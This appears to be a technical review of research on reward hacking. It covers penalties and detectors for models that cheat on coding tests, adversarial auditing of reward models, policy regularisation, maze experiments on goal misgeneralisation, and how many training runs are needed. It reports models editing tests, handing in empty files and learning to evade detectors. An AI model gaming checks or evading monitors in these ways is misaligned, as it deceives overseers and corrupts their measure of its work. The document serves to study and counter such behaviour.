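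Jiang and colleagues continued ten of these runs. The model handed in an empty file in 41% of attempts at step 120, 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360. Over the same steps, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 7.2% and then 2.2%. None of the ten runs produced a cheating pass at step 360, so a researcher who measured only cheating would have considered the penalty a complete success.

The researchers compared these runs with ten that used their own detector, HackTrace, which reads the model's internal activity while it writes the code. In the HackTrace runs, an honest pass lost only 0.05 reward on average, and honest passes still made up 21.8% of attempts at step 360. But one HackTrace run also ended with almost nothing but empty files.

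The first set of labels for the self-report probe missed many failed attempts to cheat, and refitting the probe on fuller labels largely fixed the problem. With the refitted probe, the model still passed honestly in 26.2% of attempts over steps 260–360. The researchers also tried applying the original probe's penalty only to the part of the score above 0.5. This raised honest passes over the same steps from 6.2% to 17.1%, but the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 0.6% to 5.2%.

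### When a detector is right at first and wrong later

A designer measures a detector's error rates on the model's behaviour at the time of testing, but training then changes that behaviour. Suppose 60 of every 100 attempts are honest, 39 are cheats that the detector flags, and one is a cheat that it misses. The detector catches 39 of 40 cheats, or 97.5%. The penalty soon eliminates the 39, but the remaining cheat earns the full reward every time, while honest attempts succeed only sometimes. Training therefore makes that cheat more common, whether or not the model understands or intends this. Eventually the detector catches almost none of the cheating, although the detector hasn't changed.

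Jiang and colleagues saw this happen with a text-based detector, which judges a solution by the words and word pairs in its files. The detector's AUC on passing solutions from training fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones. Over steps 121–240 of eight continued runs, 46% of the passing solutions in training cheated, compared with 1.5% over the same steps with HackTrace as the penalty. When the researchers later applied HackTrace to the cheating solutions from the text-based runs, it flagged 96% of them, so the cheating had remained recognisable.

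The difference was smaller on the new problems. The table gives cheating as a share of passing solutions and honest passes as a share of all attempts, with λ = 10 throughout. The third detector uses 22 features of the final files, such as how the tests have changed and how many expected outputs appear in the code.

| Detector | Runs (early, late) | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
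|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 17, 7 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| HackTrace | 16, 12 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| 22 features | 12, 8 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% |

After 120 steps, the text-based penalty still looked fairly good. How badly it failed later varied greatly between runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is 0.5% to 47.6%. Elsewhere the paper reports 13–14% cheating and 10% honest passes for the same penalty, possibly because it averages the runs differently. The size of the effect on new problems is therefore uncertain, but cheating rises and honest passes fall in both sets of figures.

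Jiang and colleagues call HackTrace behaviour-supervised because it was trained on labels that mark any attempt to cheat, successful or not. Those labels alone can't explain the gap between 46% and 1.5%, because the text-based detector was trained on the same collection of attempts. Reading the model's internal activity wasn't essential either, since the detector with 22 features reads only the files and held up just as well. These runs suggest that a detector lasts longer if it relies on something a cheating solution can't easily do without. In a related result, Wong and colleagues found that detectors that give the model more information during training suppress hacking better, but models also evade them more often.

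### Penalising results instead of appearances

One reply is to stop judging how a solution looks and check what it does. Let V be 1 if a solution passes the visible tests and H be 1 if it passes hidden ones. The reward could then be

V − pV(1 − H),

so a solution loses p only if it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A cheat gains nothing by looking honest. The penalty with which Khalifa and colleagues reduced hacking in Countdown-Code works this way, with an exact check of the arithmetic in place of hidden tests.

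A penalty on results requires a reliable check of the result, and if the designer has one, it may be simpler to reward H directly. Such a penalty also falls on honest mistakes. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with strong penalties, honest solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones made up 9–12% of all attempts, or more than a third of the honest passes. Penalising these more heavily than an empty file could again teach the model to hand in nothing.

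Whether a cheat succeeded is also a poor label for training a detector. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful cheats as cheating, the detectors learned to treat failed attempts as honest. On problems where the model could edit the tests, these detectors had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for recognising attempts, compared with 0.95 or more when the labels covered every attempt. Missing failed attempts matters even though they earn no reward, because a model that keeps trying to cheat may eventually succeed.

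### Training the detector against an opponent

Another reply is to update the detector as the cheating changes. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this before the main training begins. Their reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, which stays fixed. They train two opponents against it. A language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high scores from the reward model, and a small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise answers that exploit flaws in it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and gives the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker receives

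R + k log A,

where R is the reward model's score and the constant k controls how much the Hacker gains by deceiving the Auditor. The researchers also limit how far the Hacker can drift from its original behaviour. After a warm-up, they update the Auditor only when the Hacker is fooling it. They also keep old exploits that the Auditor found difficult and train on them again, so that it doesn't forget them.

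They then freeze the Auditor and use it to train another language model, whose reward is

R × A^γ.

The exponent γ sets how sharply the reward falls as the estimated probability that an answer is genuine falls. The Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with those probabilities keep 79% and 4% of their reward. If R is positive, the reduced reward can't fall below zero, so a false alarm can at most cancel an honest answer's reward. But if R is negative, the formula raises a suspicious answer's reward towards zero.

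The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's examples without an Auditor, to separate the Auditor's effect from that of the examples.

| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of answer, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
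| Exploits visible tests in programming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best on all three measures, and the model lost little or no ability. It solved 38.4% of programming problems on the first try, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. But it still exploited the tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor wrongly flagged 4–7% of genuine answers and missed 5–9% of exploitative ones. They also report an average AUC of 0.82. Those error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the two results probably come from different samples. The Auditor may therefore make more errors on answers in general than the reported rates suggest.

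The method requires access to the reward model's internal activity and an extra round of training with two opponents. γ also has to be chosen separately for each task, and if it is too high, the model loses reward for good answers. The Auditor works best on the kinds of exploit it was trained on. An Auditor trained on agreement with users reduced the exploitation of tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on programming reduced it to 19.6%. Because the Auditor stays frozen during the main training, it can become outdated. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a determined opponent can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training, but they don't test this over much longer training.

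### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't recognise every flaw in the reward can instead limit how far the agent moves from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a method by Laidlaw and colleagues called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). A policy's occupancy μ is the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends taking each action in each state. ORPO maximises

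J(π) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref).

J(π) is the agent's average return under the designer's reward, and σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. r is the correlation between the designer's reward and the true reward under the trusted policy. χ² measures how far the agent's occupancy has moved from the trusted policy's. It is calculated by dividing the agent's occupancy by the trusted policy's for each state and action, subtracting 1, squaring the result, and averaging over what the trusted policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

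Liu and colleagues consider every true reward that has correlation r with the designer's reward, and train the agent for the worst of them. They first rescale the designer's reward so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. If m is the agent's average rescaled reward, the worst case is

rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Suppose a trusted agent ends its episodes equally often in four rooms. The designer's reward is +1 in rooms A and B and −1 in rooms C and D, and r is 0.6.

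| Policy | Designer's reward | χ² | ORPO objective | Worst-case true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always A | 1 | 3 | −0.39 | −0.53 |

The last two policies earn the same designer's reward. The true reward could be −0.53 in A, 1.73 in B and −0.6 in the other rooms, and still have a correlation of 0.6 with the designer's reward. An agent that always chooses A may have found a flaw in the designer's reward, while one that divides its time between A and B gets a true reward of at least 0.6. Because the formula subtracts m², it penalises the agent only for departures beyond those needed to earn more reward.

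Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, a pandemic, glucose control, a tomato-watering grid world and language-model training, with five runs in each. It had better worst-case returns than ORPO and competitive true returns. The worst-case comparison favours their method, because the method optimises that worst case and they chose r by the same measure. In traffic and the pandemic, they also averaged returns over 1,000 possible true rewards for each of several values of r. Their agents earned more than ORPO's, with less variation.

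Both methods depend on an r that the designer can't measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose r by search, with values ranging from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose control. Setting r too low makes the agent overly cautious, and setting it too high leaves the agent open to flaws in the reward. The guarantee covers only what the trusted policy sometimes does. Elsewhere the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the agent should stay away, but the network that estimates occupancy can miss such rare situations. Liu and colleagues had to train this network much longer than in the original ORPO. The part of their error bound that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

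Neither method would correct the fixed-location proxy in a maze where the cheese is always in the corner. The designer's reward is the true reward in that maze, so r is 1 and the penalty in both formulas disappears. Choosing a lower r anyway would keep the agent closer to the trusted policy. If that policy also goes to the corner, the agent would have even less incentive to go anywhere else.

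## How can one tell whether a penalty changed the goal?

Suppose that agents trained with a conditional penalty reach the cheese in 60% of new mazes where it lies outside the corner, and agents trained without one reach it in 40%. The penalised agents could score higher without having learned to seek cheese. They may navigate better and run into the cheese more often on their way to the corner. They may have learned to avoid the corner and wander until they come across the cheese. Or they may head for the middle of the maze, which is closer than the corner to most of the places where the cheese appears.

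### Scoring the agent on the proxy

Measuring the proxy return as well as the true return helps to separate these explanations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated both for their agents on 256 distinguishing levels, using a proxy reward that played no part in training. In the corner maze, the proxy reward was 1 for the first visit to the corner. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is hard to define, they measured how many keys the agent carried on average. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so any keys beyond three are useless.

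They also tested the agents on 256 ordinary levels to check their skill. This test can help identify penalised agents that have learned to avoid the corner, because they will fail on ordinary levels, where the cheese is in the corner.

| What the agent does | Cheese elsewhere: reaches it | Cheese elsewhere: visits the corner | Cheese in the corner: reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner and stays | Rarely | Nearly always | Nearly always |
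| Goes to the cheese | Nearly always | Rarely | Nearly always |
| Goes to the cheese but avoids the corner | Nearly always | Never | Never |
| Checks the corner, then looks for the cheese | Often | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Wanders | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Both scores need a reference point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put walls on about a quarter of the squares at random without checking that a route to the cheese remained, so even a perfect agent can't always reach it. A cheese-seeking agent will also sometimes pass through the corner. Agents trained only on mazes with randomly placed cheese can show how much success to expect and how often an agent visits the corner by accident.

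Return is also a poor measure of how the agent found the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that takes 30 steps gets a return of 0.97 and one that takes 120 steps gets 0.89. The ratio of steps taken to the length of the shortest route distinguishes seeking from wandering much better. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by average episode length, but caution that an agent that gets stuck in a minority of mazes can average 200 steps when its median is 4.

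### Showing and hiding the cue

In a paired test, like those in *Spurious Tool Use*, the agent faces the same situation twice, with only the cue changed. Subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of task difficulty, but the cue may have an effect unrelated to training. On one set of factual questions, adding a line that normally opens a Python script raised Python use by 4.6 percentage points in the agent trained with that cue, but by 5.3 points in an agent trained without it and 3.1 points in the untrained model.

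In the corner maze, an experimenter can blank the layer of the observation that marks the cheese and leave everything else alone. Suppose the agents reach the cheese's square at these rates:

| Agent | Cheese visible | Cheese hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| With penalty | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The penalised agent's success is 20 points higher, but only 13 of those points come from a stronger response to the cheese. The other 7 come from a change in where the agent goes regardless of the cheese.

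Hiding the cheese might confuse the agent, which never has to act on a blank cheese layer in training because the episode ends when it eats the cheese. Moving the cheese to another square in the same maze avoids this problem, and an agent that seeks cheese should then change its route. The equivalent test in the T-maze is to reverse the sign without moving the target.

### Giving the agent a choice

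A choice test makes the agent pick between two possible goals. Mini and colleagues found that distance influenced the choice, so to compare the cheese with the corner, the experimenter can select mazes where both are equally far from the start and the routes fork early. A second test can put the cheese and an unfamiliar object in the same maze, both away from the corner. If the agent goes to each equally often, it may have learned to seek any object outside the corner.

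Ramanauskas and Şimşek built mazes without dead ends so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Brown and Young also recorded how often the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. Leaving out such episodes can make a penalty look better than it is. Suppose an unpenalised agent reaches the cheese in 45% of episodes and the corner in 55%, while a penalised agent reaches the cheese in 45%, the corner in 15% and neither in 40%. Among episodes in which the agent reaches either object, the cheese's share rises from 45% to 75%, although the penalised agent reaches the cheese no more often than the unpenalised one.

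### Five ways to train the same agent

An experiment to isolate the penalty's effect could use the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where ordinary training takes about 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor. The results would be easier to interpret if the maze were changed so that entering the corner ended the episode in every arm of the experiment. Each episode would then end with the agent reaching the cheese, the corner or neither.

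The figures in the table are undiscounted and based on a reward of 1 for the cheese. The last column shows how much less reward an agent gets on average if it always goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

| Arm | Levels with cheese elsewhere | Change to the reward | Loss from always going to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2% | None | 0.02 |
| Conditional penalty | 2% | −4 for entering the corner when the cheese is elsewhere | 0.10 |
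| Unconditional penalty | 2% | −0.5 for every entry to the corner | 0.03 |
| More distinguishing levels | 10% | None | 0.10 |
| Late conditional penalty | 2% | −4, but only after ordinary training | 0.02, then 0.10 |

Under the T-maze rule, a penalty of 4 at a 2% share has the same average effect as a 10% share without a penalty, because 0.02 × (1 + 4) = 0.10 × 1. No unconditional penalty can match this effect without also making the agent avoid the corner when the cheese is there.

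The late arm should start from copies of the finished no-penalty agents and train them for another 200 million steps, the same number that the conditional arm trains for in total. The original agents should also train for another 200 million steps without a penalty. Otherwise, any improvement in the late arm might come from the extra training.

All arms should use the same network, algorithm and range of cheese positions, with some positions withheld for the test. The agent trained on more distinguishing levels encounters cheese in more places, so testing it on the withheld positions would show whether it has learned more than those places.

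### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Success when the cheese is elsewhere | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss determines what the agent learns | The conditional penalty does as well as 10% distinguishing levels; the unconditional penalty barely helps | Fewer corner visits; no change on ordinary levels |
| The number of examples matters more | Only the arm with 10% distinguishing levels improves much | The conditional arm still visits the corner |
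| The penalty makes agents timid | The conditional arm doesn't improve | Fewer corner visits, but more episodes end with neither |
| The penalty teaches agents to avoid the corner | The penalised arms improve | They do worse when the cheese is in the corner |
| Early goals persist | The late arm does worse than the conditional arm | Late agents still favour the corner in choice tests |

If a conditional penalty has no effect, the agent may have seen too few distinguishing levels, or the penalty may only have rescaled returns in a way that the algorithm ignores. The five arms can't distinguish between these explanations. In the conditional arm, the agent seems unlikely to avoid the corner, because 98% of the levels reward it for going there.

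### Why a few training runs mislead

Suppose a researcher trains one agent with the penalty and one without, then tests each on 256 levels. If their success rates are 60% and 40%, the difference is more than four standard errors, so the two agents almost certainly behave differently. But the penalty may not be the reason, because the random seed alone can change an agent's preferences. Testing on more levels would measure these two agents more precisely, but would not show what another seed would have produced.

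*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two reward objectives and measured how far its behaviour depended on a particular input. With one objective, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, but the second was in the opposite direction to the other two. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the objectives.

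Comparisons based on five runs each can also mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten agents trained with identical settings into two groups of five, and a standard test found a difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer got p = 0.031 when they compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm.

Runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On two of them, the estimated uncertainty was larger with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to agree. The study still found little benefit from more than five runs on most tasks. Stopping at five may be reasonable for comparing average scores, but it is risky when agents trained in the same way can end up with different goals.

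In the worst case, each agent always goes to the cheese or always goes to the corner. Suppose 40% of agents seek the cheese with or without the penalty. With three agents per arm, the penalised arm will contain more cheese-seekers than the unpenalised arm 34% of the time, which would look like an improvement of at least 33 percentage points. If the penalty raises the share to 60%, the penalised arm will fail to contain more cheese-seekers 46% of the time.

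Many studies don't examine how results vary between training runs. *SoK* (2026) reviews 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and finds that 38 don't discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

### How many agents would be enough?

Let σ be the standard deviation of success rates between agents trained in the same way, and let Δ be the difference to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

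n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

agents. With Δ = 0.2, this is about 392σ². *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that σ must describe the spread between independent training runs. Using the spread between test questions, or between successive points in one run, gives a meaningless answer.

| Standard deviation between agents | Agents per arm, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
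| 0.3 | 36 |
| 0.49 (every agent succeeds always or never) | 95 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula treats σ as known. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) reports simulations in which even a difference of twice the standard deviation took slightly more than ten runs per group to detect with 80% probability. Ten or twelve agents per arm is therefore a sensible minimum.

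Published values of σ vary with what the researchers measure. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) gives average variances of 0.0025 and 0.0038 for success at two maze tasks the agents had learned, or standard deviations of 5 to 6 percentage points. σ could be much larger when the cheese moves, because agents that perform equally well in training may then do very different things.

If the researcher compares the conditional arm with each of the other four arms, each comparison also has its own chance of a false alarm. Colas and colleagues suggested in 2018 dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, this raises the worst-case requirement from 95 agents per arm to 134, or 670 in total. Including the extra training for the no-penalty agents, the experiment would take about 540 hours on one graphics processor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used about 1,200 hours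 for their main experiments.

The corner maze experiment used eight trained agents per setting. In the worst case, comparing two settings with eight agents each could reliably detect only a difference of about 70 percentage points. That is enough to reveal a near-total failure, but a rise from 40% to 60% would have only about a 13% chance of being detected.

Far fewer test episodes are needed. Suppose σ is 0.2 and each agent plays one episode on each test level. With 10 levels, measurement error raises the number of agents needed per arm from 16 to 24. With 100 levels, it raises the number only to 17, and adding more levels hardly helps. Testing every agent on the same 100 to 250 levels of each kind should therefore be enough for the main comparison.

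The arms can share random seeds as well as test levels. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every method and averaged the differences between matching runs. Pairing runs by seed increases precision only if runs with the same seed tend to give similar results, so the calculation above doesn't assume this gain. The study also averaged each agent's score over its last few checkpoints, because some agents' scores fluctuated by 5 to 21 points late in training.

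A pilot with about 20 agents per arm would give a first estimate of σ. Smaller pilots tend to underestimate it. In one example from the 2018 paper, the correct σ gave a sample size of 17 runs per group, but a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs gave only seven. The researcher should also plot every agent's success rate, because an average rise from 40% to 60% could mean that all the agents improved by 20 points, or that one in five switched from the corner to the cheese while the rest didn't change.
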